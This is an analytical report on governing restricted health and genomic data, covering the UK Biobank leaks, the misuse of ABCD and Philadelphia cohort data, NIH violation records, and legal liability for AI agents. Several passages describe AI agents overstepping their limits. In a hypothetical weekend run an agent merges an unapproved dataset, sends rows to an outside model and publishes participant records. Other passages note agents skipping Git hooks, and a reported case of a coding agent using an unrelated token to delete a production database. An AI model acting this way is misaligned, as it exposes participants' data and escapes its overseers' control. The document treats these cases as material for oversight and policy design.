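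### What the committee and the authorities concluded

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, including the output check, a dedicated security team, audits of whether researchers have deleted old downloads, and a rule that a standing committee of the board must be told of any incident within 24 hours. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) describes the committee as independent, but all five members already chaired or sat on other UK Biobank committees, and one chaired the committee that reviews access applications. The report is still fairly frank, and includes an admission that UK Biobank had been too slow to police researchers' use of the data.

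In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, the campaign group medConfidential identifies a more serious omission. The committee published no analysis of how many users had used the platform's download function, or for which data. Without that analysis, outsiders can't judge whether such exports were rare or whether these three were just the ones somebody tried to sell. UK Biobank had begun to review the platform's archived logs, which go back to mid-2024, but it obtained them only after the incident.

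Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue after a researcher gets access, and that audit logs need to be tied to institutions' responsibility for what happens to the data. UK Biobank's experience supports this, because if nobody reads the logs until after a tip-off, they can help explain the leak but it is too late for them to limit it.

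The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sent UK Biobank questions about the incident. The ICO's criminal investigations section separately asked whether a third party had committed an offense under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data. The ICO had not published a decision when the committee reported in June.

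The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), issued on July 2, covers organizations that hold human genomic data and receive UK government funding. It sets expectations for how they decide who gets access, how those users reach the data, and what to consider when applicants are abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance relies on secure data environments, controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes, a widely used framework for assessing whether data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe.

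UK Biobank had adopted the Five Safes before the leaks. For "safe settings" it relied on a contract with security requirements, and for "safe outputs" it reviewed researchers' publications. Neither would stop someone from taking a table off the platform or uploading a data file to GitHub. An organization can satisfy all five headings on paper without preventing leaks, so the guidance will help mainly if it leads data holders to build technical controls.

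### Whether de-identified records put anyone at risk

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers before it releases data. It also withholds free-text medical notes and rare occupations, and gives locations only on request, usually to the nearest square kilometer or a similar area. In his reply to the Guardian, Collins (2026) told participants that after 14 years there was no evidence of any of them "being unwillingly identified". Genetic data are unique to a person, but identifying someone from a leaked sequence would require a second sequence from the same person with a name attached.

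The Guardian tested the claim with a volunteer's help. Digital Health reports that a journalist found the volunteer's hospital records using only a month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank points out that the volunteer cooperated, but relatives, colleagues and former partners often know the same facts and can use them without anyone's cooperation. medConfidential argues in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) that de-identification protects people only from strangers. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) argue that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification and that UK Biobank has played this down.

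A rough calculation partly supports both sides. Participants were 40 to 69 years old when they joined between 2006 and 2010, so their births span about 400 months, and about 1,200 of them share any given birth month. Suppose one person in 2,000 has a particular operation in a particular month. On average, about 0.6 of those 1,200 people would then match by chance. Someone who knew that their neighbor was in the study would find a single matching record a little over half the time. But only about 2% of people in that age group joined, so someone who didn't know whether their neighbor had taken part would usually find no match or mistake a stranger for the neighbor.

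The searcher might also know the date of a second event, such as another operation. If that event is as rare as the first and independent of it, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.0003. Since the neighbor has a 2% chance of being in the data, a match would then be right about 98% of the time, even if the searcher had no idea beforehand whether the neighbor took part.

UK Biobank is therefore probably right that putting names to a whole leaked file would be hard, but an acquaintance could find one person in it, as its critics say. The 14-year record is weak evidence against this risk, because a person who looks up a neighbor has no reason to report it. The committee acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence" on re-identification and recommended outside research. That research should cover newer AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Searching social media for dated health events is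 tedious for a person, but an agent could do it for thousands of people at little cost.

### When an agent publishes the code

Suppose the diabetes laboratory finishes its paper and tells its agent to publish the code so that others can reproduce the results. UK Biobank's researchers leaked records at this step, and an agent could do the same in several ways. It may include a sample of the real data so that the code runs for anyone who downloads it. Its notebooks may still contain tables it printed while working. It may save output from the real data for an automated test to compare against. Because it was told to make the results reproducible, it might even treat a repository without the input data as incomplete.

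The UK Biobank leaks don't show whether agents would re-share restricted data more or less often than people. An agent can open every file before it publishes, which a tired researcher may not do. But it can also publish many more repositories, and someone has to tell it that the data are restricted.

UK Biobank advises researchers to read through their code before sharing it, check it again before publication, and use two features of Git, the program that tracks changes to code. A ".gitignore" file lists files that Git should leave out, and a hook is a script that Git can run before it saves a change, for example to look for participant numbers. Both help guard against forgetfulness, but an agent that can edit the repository can usually edit the ".gitignore" file, and it can skip a hook with a single command option. The laboratory should run the decisive check on a server that the agent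 doesn't control.

That check has to cover the repository's whole history. If an agent uploads a data file by mistake and deletes it in the next version, Git still keeps the earlier version, and anyone who copies the repository gets the file.

After publication, the laboratory depends on others to find any exposed records. UK Biobank's tools search GitHub, Hugging Face and other public sites every day and should reach a new repository within 24 hours. A fast scan first checks every version of every file for patterns such as participant numbers. AI agents then read the repository, work out what the project does, and judge whether it exposes real records. Staff validate the findings. UK Biobank gives no error rate for this system.

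An agent trying to be careful could make such a leak harder to find. If it replaced the participant numbers with row numbers, believing this made the data safe to publish, the fast scan would find no participant numbers. The AI reviewers might still recognize the table as real data, but UK Biobank could no longer use the participant numbers to trace it to a project.

| Check | When it can catch the leak | What it can miss |
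|---|---|---|
| Keep records off the machine where the agent prepares public code | Before publication | Values copied from tables the agent has already seen |
| Examine every file that leaves the platform | Before publication | Records hidden in results or model weights |
| Scan the repository and its history on a separate server | Before publication | Records without recognizable participant numbers |
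| Have a person approve publication | Before publication | A few rows in a long notebook |
| Search public sites every day | Usually within a day of publication | Repositories with no visible link to the study |
| Wait for a tip-off or a press report | At any time after publication, or never | Anything that nobody reports |

A day is also long enough for others to copy the files. Software Heritage, one of the sites where UK Biobank has had to pursue leaked data, archives public code so that it survives if the original disappears, and removing a file from GitHub doesn't remove the archived copy.

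The simplest precaution is to let the agent prepare a private repository but give it no permission to publish. A person can then copy only the scripts and documentation into a new repository with no history, clear printed output from the notebooks, and add a few rows of invented data so the code runs. The person should make up those rows without using participants' records, since artificial data generated from real records may count as a data derivative.

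## The ABCD Study: approved data used for an unapproved purpose

When a researcher with valid access runs a forbidden analysis on a private computer, outsiders may have nothing to find until the results are published, whereas anyone can find a file leaked on a public website. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), published in the New York Times on January 24, reported a case of this kind that involved no AI agent. A small group had used NIH data to write at least 16 papers claiming biological differences in intelligence between races.

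The data came from two studies. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, whose security rules later delayed Andrew Lynn's work, gave more than 11,000 children regular brain scans and clinical tests and took DNA samples. The Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort collected similar data from about 9,500. Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, obtained both datasets. He worked with three people who were not eligible for access: John Fuerst, a graduate student; Emil Kirkegaard, a blogger in Denmark; and Jordan Lasker, who writes online about race and intelligence.

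### Three requests for the Philadelphia data

Pesta submitted three requests for the Philadelphia data in 2018, which he drafted with Fuerst. The trial judge in a later lawsuit, *Bryan J. Pesta v. Laura Bloomberg*, quotes all three (Polster, 2024). The last concerns polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait.

| Request | Stated purpose | What Pesta did |
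|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Explain why brain structure differs between the sexes while cognitive ability barely does | Never reviewed the data for this purpose |
| July 2018 | Test whether ancestry predicts mental health | Never reviewed the data for this purpose |
| September 2018 | Study how the way polygenic scores are built affects their validity across ancestry groups, for education and schizophrenia | A year later, had not finished the schizophrenia analysis or written about how to build the scores |

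None of the requests disclosed that the group mainly wanted to study a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence. In March 2018, Fuerst had told Pesta by email that asking about sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get the data, according to McIntire. Kirkegaard suggested using "usual medical terms" to hide the nature of other studies.

In August 2019, the four men published a paper on the Philadelphia data. They concluded that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and that genes were probably the reason. The data can't support that conclusion, because ancestry in the United States is also associated with poverty, schooling and discrimination, and the analysis measured family circumstances only by the parents' education. Geneticists criticized the paper for discounting these explanations.

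In *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ.*, appeals court judge White describes several violations that NIH eventually found. Pesta had studied intelligence under the July request, which covered mental health. He had also uploaded participants' genetic data, without NIH's approval, to a server in the Netherlands that ran HIrisPlex-S, a forensic program that predicts skin, hair and eye color from DNA. Pesta called this an oversight and said NIH had let other researchers use the program.

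He had also failed to report the paper when he renewed the July request. He filed the renewal one day after the journal accepted the paper and one day before it came out. Finally, Fuerst apparently had some of the data and refused to destroy them, and Pesta, as principal investigator, was responsible for him.

These findings concern the approved requests and the agreement's other terms, not the limits in the participants' consent. That distinction may mean little to the families in the ABCD Study, several of whom told McIntire they would never have agreed to take part had they known about this use.

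### From publication to punishment

Researchers at other institutions, including the geneticist Kevin Bird, learned from the paper what the group had done, and within weeks they complained to Cleveland State. On September 19, 2019, 17 months after the first request, NIH ordered Pesta to stop working with the Philadelphia data.

NIH took another 20 months to reach its findings. In the meantime, it renewed the September request and approved Pesta's application for the ABCD data. McIntire asked why, and NIH didn't answer. The university left the investigation to NIH and kept certifying Pesta's compliance, although Bird's letter had warned that he might have uploaded data to a foreign website. White describes this as negligence at most.

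In May 2021, NIH barred Pesta from its controlled-access data for three years, the most serious penalty it had ever given a principal investigator. Cleveland State reprimanded him and appointed a committee of professors, who found four instances of research misconduct. These included using the data without authorization, publishing without NIH's permission, and using, without the university's approval, money from a foundation he ran with Fuerst. A second committee, which included members of Pesta's own union, unanimously supported dismissal, and the university fired him in February 2022.

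Fuerst and others continued to use the ABCD data in papers after NIH banned Pesta, who had not published anything based on the data by then. Their 2024 book mentions the study about 200 times. Pesta said he had destroyed his data, but he couldn't say whether Fuerst had copied anything from the computer in Pesta's home. The public did not learn how the group had obtained the data until McIntire's article, roughly five years after NIH approved the request.

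### The study's reply and the charge of censorship

In their reply, *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the ABCD Study's scientists agree that Pesta misled NIH, used the data for purposes he hadn't described and shared them with an unauthorized person. They object that he published no articles from the ABCD data himself, but McIntire attributes the 16 papers to the group.

The scientists also explain that they didn't publicize the case earlier because no confidential information had been released, most of the material was on blogs or in obscure outlets, and they didn't want to amplify it. They add that the problem had seemed to be one of interpretation rather than a breach of data protections. That is hard to reconcile with the unauthorized sharing and with the ABCD Study's own answers to families, which describe "improper data sharing, access, and analyses". The worry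 about amplifying the claims was reasonable, but staying silent meant that families heard about the misuse from a reporter.

Misuse can also harm people whose names never leak. The Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* reports that members of the Havasupai Tribe gave DNA for diabetes research in the early 1990s, and scientists later used it to study topics the tribe considered taboo.

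Pesta denies misleading NIH and says that finding the cause of gaps in test scores would help Black Americans. He sued the university, arguing that it had punished him for his conclusions. Both courts ruled against him, the second in November 2025. His best argument was that the September request had named intelligence as a variable and proposed analyzing White and African American participants separately. Judge White rejected this argument because the request was about methods for building scores, whereas the paper drew causal conclusions about race. She did find one or two procedural shortcomings in the university's investigation, including an apparent failure to pass Pesta's questions to witnesses.

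Jerrard (2026), in *The Activist Veto*, a newsletter of the National Association of Scholars, objects to the response as a whole, calling it an "activist outcry to censor such data". She accepts that the data were improperly released but argues that misuse shouldn't make publicly funded data inaccessible. She also cites a 2022 complaint by James Lee that NIH withholds dbGaP data from scientists whose research might enter "forbidden territory".

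If NIH does turn away honest applicants because of their topic, that is worth debating, and it gives other applicants a reason to disguise their plans. But it doesn't excuse sending the genetic data of thousands of children to an unapproved server. In *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, Derrington condemns the group's work but shares part of the concern, because judging whether a question is appropriate exposes access decisions to bias and political change. In early 2025, within weeks of the change of administration, NIH removed references to skin color, ancestry and ethnicity from one large database's description of stigmatizing research, although the participants' consent hadn't changed.

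### NIH's record of violations

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations up to July 1, 2018, equal to about 0.1% of the 42,292 approved requests. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes individual cases, including seven in which research went beyond the approved request. In two of the seven, the research also broke the dataset's use limitation, and NIH suspended the researchers' access for six months. It suspended access for three months in the other five.

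About a third of the 38 cases involved mistakes by NIH or its committees. A software bug recorded a rejection as an approval. NIH twice swapped the labels on a dataset limited to non-profit research and one open to general research. An agent that read those labels correctly would still have applied the wrong limits.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the next six years. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) reports 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024:

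| Type of violation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Final paper didn't cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on secondary use | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Data not de-identified | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

NIH's committees imposed penalties in eight incidents. They often imposed none on researchers who had identified the violation themselves and quickly corrected it.

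McIntire counts at least 63 cases since 2007 in which NIH data were improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or exposed to theft. The two official lists together contain 78 cases. Leaving out the ten cases about missing citations and the five about publishing too early gives 63, which may be how the Times reached its figure.

NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests since 2007, so even 63 cases is a rate below 0.1%. But that rate includes only the violations NIH learned about. NIH relies heavily on researchers' pledges to comply. Its committees read annual renewals and close-out reports, but otherwise NIH learns of violations when researchers report themselves or somebody else complains. GAO concluded that NIH may be missing violations that researchers don't report.

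GAO now lists its recommendation on proactive monitoring as implemented, because NIH has required its repositories to keep logs, carry out audits and verify users' identities. These measures should help against impostors, such as the researcher in China who obtained ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university. They would help much less in a case like Pesta's, because he used his real name and NIH had approved his access to both datasets.

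### Why the analysis looked like a permitted one

The July request proposed to estimate each participant's ancestry from their DNA and test whether it predicted mental health. The published paper used ancestry to predict cognitive ability. In its simplest form, either analysis fits the same equation:

outcome = a + b × ancestry + error

Both start from the same genetic files and can use the same statistical software. They differ mainly in which column is the outcome. Checking the outcome against a list of approved variables, the safeguard suggested earlier for purpose drift, would have flagged the change.

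It wouldn't have worked for the September request, which already included cognitive ability. The university's expert witness pointed out that this request had promised a correlational analysis, whereas the paper used regression to explain group differences. The distinction matters for what a researcher may conclude, but an automated check during a run could hardly rely on it. With one predictor, the regression slope is the correlation multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations:

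b = r × (standard deviation of the outcome ÷ standard deviation of ancestry)

A program can't determine from b whether the researcher is comparing methods or preparing a claim about race, which may first appear in the manuscript. Presenting a project as methods research can also make it easier to approve, because DUO permits such research by default.

Some forbidden analyses are never written up. Kirkegaard wrote that unpublished analyses were still useful "because they allow us to validate our beliefs privately". NIH's committees would have no manuscript to compare with the approved request in such cases.

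The Petrie-Flom Center article recommends audits, confirmation of ethics approval and stricter access to children's DNA. Audits could help if they covered the analyses themselves. But an ethics board would probably have received the same misleading description that NIH did. NIH's new training and knowledge test wouldn't stop applicants who understand the rules well enough to disguise their plans.

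Derrington suggests requiring researchers to work on a central platform, as All of Us does. This would have kept the data off Pesta's home computer, made the upload and any copying much harder, and let NIH end the group's access by closing an account. But the regression would have looked ordinary there too, and such a platform still needs good controls. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity*, an audit by the health department's inspector general, found that NIH hadn't ensured that All of Us limited users' access as its own policies required.

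### What an agent's log could add

NIH had to work out what Pesta had done from his requests, his publications and his own reports. Its finding that he had used the data for an unapproved purpose was based on a second paper, which he had disclosed when closing the project. The emails about disguising the requests came out in the lawsuit he filed after the ban.

If they had used an agent, the group might have stated their real purpose in the first instruction. A full log would also contain the scripts, results and unpublished analyses. Pesta told the university that his research focus had changed over time, and the university could have checked that claim against a dated log. The log could also have shown whether anyone had started the schizophrenia analysis.

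The log would be most useful when nobody intended a violation. If the diabetes laboratory's agent began testing genetic variants against intelligence scores, a reviewer could find the step where it switched to that outcome and check whether a person had asked for the change. A person who unintentionally strays from the approved purpose may keep no record of when it happened and may not remember it accurately.

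Deliberate deception is harder to catch. People who hide their purpose from NIH can also hide it from an agent by giving it one neutral task at a time, such as estimating ancestry and then fitting a model to two columns. They can write the interpretation themselves, or turn off logging if the agent runs on their own computer.

The laboratory therefore shouldn't be the only one to keep the log. An AI company may hold part of it but isn't a party to the data agreement. For downloaded data, the university is best placed to keep the log, because it signed the agreement and can run a logging server whose records the laboratory can't edit. On a secure research platform, the operator can keep it.

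Another problem is that when a project closes, the laboratory normally has to destroy any log that contains participants' records. Pesta had closed all three Philadelphia projects by February 2021, three months before NIH announced its findings. If the laboratory had followed the destruction rule, much of an agent's log could have been gone by the time of the announcement. It would be better to keep participants' records out of the log from the start, and to save the instructions, code and variable names for several years.

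Somebody also has to read the log. The university's research office could check it during the project, and the data access committee could review a summary at each annual renewal. NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted data in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. Reviewing a summary for each request for 20 minutes would take about 15,700 hours, or the work of roughly nine full-time staff for a year. The real number would be lower, since NIH doesn't approve every request and many projects won't use agents.

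The summary could list every outcome the agent analyzed, who asked for it and how often, next to the research use statement. The reviewers would need to know the field, since it took outside researchers to recognize the problem in Pesta's paper. The logging software should produce the list, because a researcher could omit an analysis from it, just as they could omit a paper from a renewal form.

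## Who answers when an agent combines or re-shares restricted data

A log can show which step broke a rule, but someone still has to take responsibility for the violation. A hypothetical run at the diabetes laboratory helps show how the existing rules divide that responsibility.

### A weekend run

Besides its diabetes data, the laboratory holds a dbGaP dataset from a kidney study whose participants agreed to health research of any kind. NIH approved this dataset for a separate project on kidney transplants. Before going home on Friday evening, a postdoctoral fellow who is an approved user on both projects asks the agent to improve the diabetes model and get the code ready for other researchers.

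At 9 p.m. the agent finds the kidney files in a shared folder and merges them with the diabetes study's table. To check the merge, it prints 40 rows, which its program sends to a model on an AI company's servers. The laboratory pays for this service but didn't name it in either data access request. On Saturday at noon the agent creates a public page on a code-sharing site and uploads the code and a sample table of 25 participants' records so others can run the code. The fellow opens the log on Monday at 3 p.m.

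| Step | Duty broken under the NIH agreement | Who owed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the datasets | Use each dataset only for its approved project (terms 1 and 2) | The university and the approved users |
| Sending 40 rows to the AI company | Give the data to nobody outside the approved request (term 6), and possibly keep them confidential (term 5) | The university and the approved users for term 6, the approved users for term 5 |
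| Posting 25 records | Terms 5 and 6 again, and keep the data secure (term 7) | The same people, with the university also responsible for security |

The merge doesn't conflict with either group's consent, as long as the laboratory uses the merged table only for diabetes research. But NIH approved the kidney data for transplant research, and the diabetes project needed an amendment before it could add a dataset, so the laboratory must answer to the committees for both. This is true even though the agent picked the file, because term 1 limits the research use, no matter who or what carries it out.

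NIH's notice on generative AI covers data sent through any interface, so a university would have little basis for arguing under term 6 that only the agent distributed the data.

Term 5 adds a duty under federal law. Data in NIH's repositories carry a Certificate of Confidentiality under section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act. The NIH agreement requires approved users to follow the certificate whether or not NIH funds them. They may not give "identifiable, sensitive information" about a participant to anyone unconnected with the research. This rule can still apply to a record after names are removed, because the statute covers information that carries even a very small risk of identifying someone.

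The certificate allows some disclosures, such as when a participant consents or when the data is for other research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. None of its exceptions covers a public web page. It is less clear whether the certificate allows disclosing the 40 rows. The university could argue that a company it pays to process data is connected with the research, but the argument would be stronger if the access request had named the company.

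The certificate also bars approved users from producing protected records in a lawsuit without the participant's consent. The university would therefore have to remove the 40 rows from the agent's log before giving the log to a court, which is another reason to keep participants' records out of logs.

### When somebody "identifies" an incident

The agreement gives the laboratory 24 hours to notify NIH, starting when "the incident is identified". Term 7 sets this deadline for unauthorized sharing, security breaches and accidental releases, and makes the university and the principal investigator responsible for meeting it. Term 8 sets the same deadline for any violation and makes the university and every approved user, including the fellow, responsible. A written report must follow within three business days of the notice, describing what happened and when, how the university is fixing it,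 and how it will prevent another incident.

The agreement doesn't define "identified". The log recorded the upload on Saturday, but nobody had read it. If the log entry counted as identification, the deadline would have passed on Sunday, before anyone knew about the upload. The more natural reading is that a person has to recognize the problem. If the fellow does so at 3 p.m. on Monday, the notice is due by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. If the university sends the notice then, the report is due on Friday.

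A public table of participants' records is obvious, but she may not recognize a line showing that the agent opened "renal_v3.csv" unless she remembers which project the file belongs to.

Someone outside the laboratory could also trigger the reporting deadline. If a stranger finds the table on Sunday and emails the university's security office, the university has arguably identified the incident even though the laboratory knows nothing about it. An automatic alert is harder to classify. Suppose a monitoring program detects the upload on Saturday and emails the principal investigator, who doesn't open the message until Monday. No person identified the incident over the weekend, but the university would struggle to defend the delay because it installed the program to detect such uploads.

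If the reporting deadline runs only from when a person notices a violation, a laboratory that never reads its logs may never have anything to report. The breach rules under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, avoid this by counting a breach as discovered once an organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence. HIPAA usually doesn't cover research copies like these, but NIH could use the same test. Until then, a laboratory could treat an alert as identification of a violation and require someone to read the log within one working day of each run.

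If the agent kept the records Kadaboina proposes and noted which clause it considered before opening the kidney files, the university could hardly argue that the problem was buried in technical output.

NIH can investigate an incident itself, and approved users have promised to support the investigation. The AI company has made no such promise, although it may hold its own copy of the 40 rows. The university can give NIH only what its contract with the company lets it obtain.

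### What binds each party

Under term 12, NIH, the university and the principal investigator are each liable for losses from their own activities, and none provides indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. NIH is liable only to the extent allowed by the Federal Tort Claims Act, which permits some lawsuits against the US government.

The principal investigator didn't start the run and may never have used the agent, but she is a party to the agreement in her own right and supervises the fellow. Whether the agent's acts count as her "activities" is open to argument. By contrast, ELIXIR-LU's *Data use agreement* (2025), from a data platform in Luxembourg, makes the principal investigator and the institution jointly liable for how users handle the data.

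The table lists each party's specific obligations to protect the records in this run. It leaves out general negligence law, which could apply to any party.

| Party | Contract, statute, both or neither |
|---|---|
| Principal investigator and fellow | Both: the NIH agreement and the certificate statute |
| University | Both: the NIH agreement, and the certificate statute through the approved users it employs |
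| Model provider | Contract: its service terms with the laboratory |
| Operators of the code-sharing site and of the connector that the agent used to reach it | Contract: their terms of use, which mainly set duties for the user |
| Agent developer | Contract if it sells the agent; perhaps neither if the agent is free software whose license disclaims liability |
| Data providers (the institutions that ran the two studies) | Both: their certifications to NIH and the rules on human research, which they didn't break |

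None of the outside companies has promised NIH anything. If the model provider keeps the 40 rows longer than its terms allow, its customer can complain, but NIH has no contract with the provider to enforce. Connector operators may also pass the duty to the user, as Sage does in its notice for Synapse.

Term 12 doesn't stop the university from negotiating an indemnity with an AI company in a separate contract. A fellow who signed up with a credit card probably accepted the company's standard terms, which often limit how much it has to pay. The university's purchasing office may therefore have more influence over who bears the loss than its lawyers do after the incident.

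The data providers did nothing wrong, but they are probably the only ones who can match the 25 records to names. The NIH agreement doesn't require anyone to tell participants about an incident, and the laboratory couldn't contact them without their names. Whether the 25 participants find out depends on NIH and the original study teams.

### What other data agreements cover

In *Toward ethical provenance tracking*, Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2025) compared 29 agreements that let one research institution download another's data. They drafted the GA4GH Model Data Access Agreement from these, with 15 categories of clause. GA4GH adopted the clauses as an official product in December 2024 (GA4GH, *Model Data Access Agreement Clauses have been approved*).

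All 29 agreements barred users from passing data to third parties by default, and they protected confidentiality in nearly identical language. They differed more on what follows a breach, as some ended immediately while others let the data holder decide whether to end them. Data holders wrote most of the agreements and shielded themselves from liability.

The model agreement would change several outcomes in the weekend run. It lets users send data to contracted service providers, such as cloud companies, so sending the 40 rows to the AI company might have been allowed under a suitable contract. It counts suspected disclosures as data breaches, so the fellow would have to report a worrying log entry before she was sure what it meant. It places legal consequences on the institution rather than the principal investigator, because Bernier and colleagues feared that personal liability would scare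 researchers away.

The data holder also can't end the model agreement merely because of a data breach. The two sides deal with the breach together, after which the university may use the data again. Bernier and colleagues argue that a right to end the agreement over small breaches could encourage researchers to hide them. This is a good argument for leniency when a university reports a breach honestly, but a much weaker one when it has ignored its own logs.

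None of the 15 categories concerns AI agents. The closest clause forbids attempts to reidentify participants and acts that someone should reasonably expect to result in reidentification. The "reasonably expect" standard suits agents well because it doesn't require proof of what an agent intended.

The limit on audits is poorly suited to agents, because a data holder may inspect only the user's security documents and probably couldn't demand an agent's log. The limit does spare small institutions the cost of a fuller audit. Bernier and colleagues began collecting agreements in 2023, when few laboratories had agents. They also left out contracts for analyzing data in place, which would be more likely to include rules about software.

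A data holder that uses the model agreement could add a clause on agents without negotiating, because the agreement lets the holder change the terms and the user can only accept them or withdraw. A useful clause would treat an agent's acts as those of the institution that runs it, require the institution to keep the log, and specify when an alert counts as notice of a breach.

### Acts done through software

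Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*).

This matters when the agent opens an account on the code-sharing site and accepts its terms. Kadaboina reads section 14 as binding the human principal, even without their knowledge. That is probably right, but the section doesn't settle who the principal is. The fellow started the agent, and only certain officials can sign contracts for the university, so the site may have a contract with her alone.

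Section 14 also covers only how contracts are formed, so it doesn't make anyone liable for publishing a participant's record. UETA's broader approach is more useful here because it treats an electronic agent as its user's tool. The drafters recognized in 1999 that software might come to act autonomously, and they left the courts to adapt.

A federal appeals court took a similar approach to hacking law in August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as having "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity never communicated with Amazon directly. The laboratory's agent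 is set up in much the same way, with its program on the university's server and its model elsewhere. By this reasoning, the fellow, not the AI company, accessed the code-sharing site.

The ruling is limited because the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, left contract and tort claims open, and suggested that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes that agents are increasingly moving to the providers' servers, where the provider may communicate with the website directly.

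Hacking law also requires intent. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes this point about agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests, when no person had decided to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a human (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the weekend run, the fellow had valid access to both datasets and the code-sharing site, so hacking law would probably not apply to anyone.

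California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) gives the text in force, section 1714.46. The California Legislature's *AB 316* shows that the bill became law on October 13, 2025, as chapter 672, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* lists January 1, 2026, as its effective date.

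The defense that an AI system is responsible for its own actions had never worked, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Air Canada tried it before a Canadian tribunal, arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. Two business groups opposed the California bill because they feared that, besides barring this defense, it would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final law expressly allows such evidence.

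If one of the 25 participants sued a California university over the weekend run, AB 316 would bar both the university and the AI company from arguing in their defense that the agent had acted alone. The university could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the company shared the blame, and the company could point out that the laboratory had given the agent permission to publish. The participant would still have to prove every element of the claim, including harm. AB 316 makes no difference to NIH, which can suspend access to all the controlled-access data covered by its genomic policy without suing anybody.

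### Controllers and processors in Europe

EU and UK data protection law assigns responsibility according to who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI agent can't be either, because only people or organizations can hold those roles.

The European Genome-phenome Archive's *EGA Data Processing Agreement* treats the archive's controlled-access genetic data as personal data, the submitting institution as the controller, and the two organizations that run the archive as processors. If the diabetes laboratory were at a British university and downloaded data from this archive, the university would normally become a controller for its own study, because it decides what to investigate. The AI company would be a processor as long as it followed the university's instructions. If it used the 40 rows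 to improve its own models, it would become a controller for that use.

The ICO, the UK regulator, concluded in a January 2026 report that organizations remain responsible for the AI agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". It also expects it to be hard to determine who is a controller and who is a processor when several companies supply parts of the system. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) quotes the ICO's view that an AI's agency doesn't remove human, and therefore organizational, responsibility.

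Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO didn't intend these early views as formal guidance. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) says the regulator was also developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that would affect agents.

For participants, the biggest difference from the NIH agreement is that European and British law lets them claim compensation from a controller whose violation harmed them. They can also claim from a processor that broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. They don't need a contract with either.

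### Who should bear the loss

There is a good case for holding only the signers responsible. The laboratory kept two projects' files in one folder, gave the agent permission to publish and left it running over a weekend. The AI company could not have known that 40 rows of glucose readings carried a restriction. If the university alone is responsible, NIH knows whom to contact and whom to suspend, and the university has a strong reason to choose its agents and suppliers carefully. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the Amazon case, likewise argues that such a tool is operated by its users, not its maker.

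The signers have much less control over how the agent behaves once it is running. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small software company. A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database. The laboratory's agent found the kidney files in much the same way. A developer could make its agent ask before it uses a credential or publishes a table. That one change would benefit every customer, and laboratories would not each have to discover the risk for themselves.

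Brinsa argues that responsibility should fall on those who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. By that standard, the laboratory, which granted the authority, would share responsibility for the weekend run with the companies that wrote the agent's built-in instructions and hold part of the log.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check them. But Google published those summaries itself, whereas the sample table appeared on a page that the laboratory's agent had created. The ruling therefore gives only limited support for holding the model provider liable.

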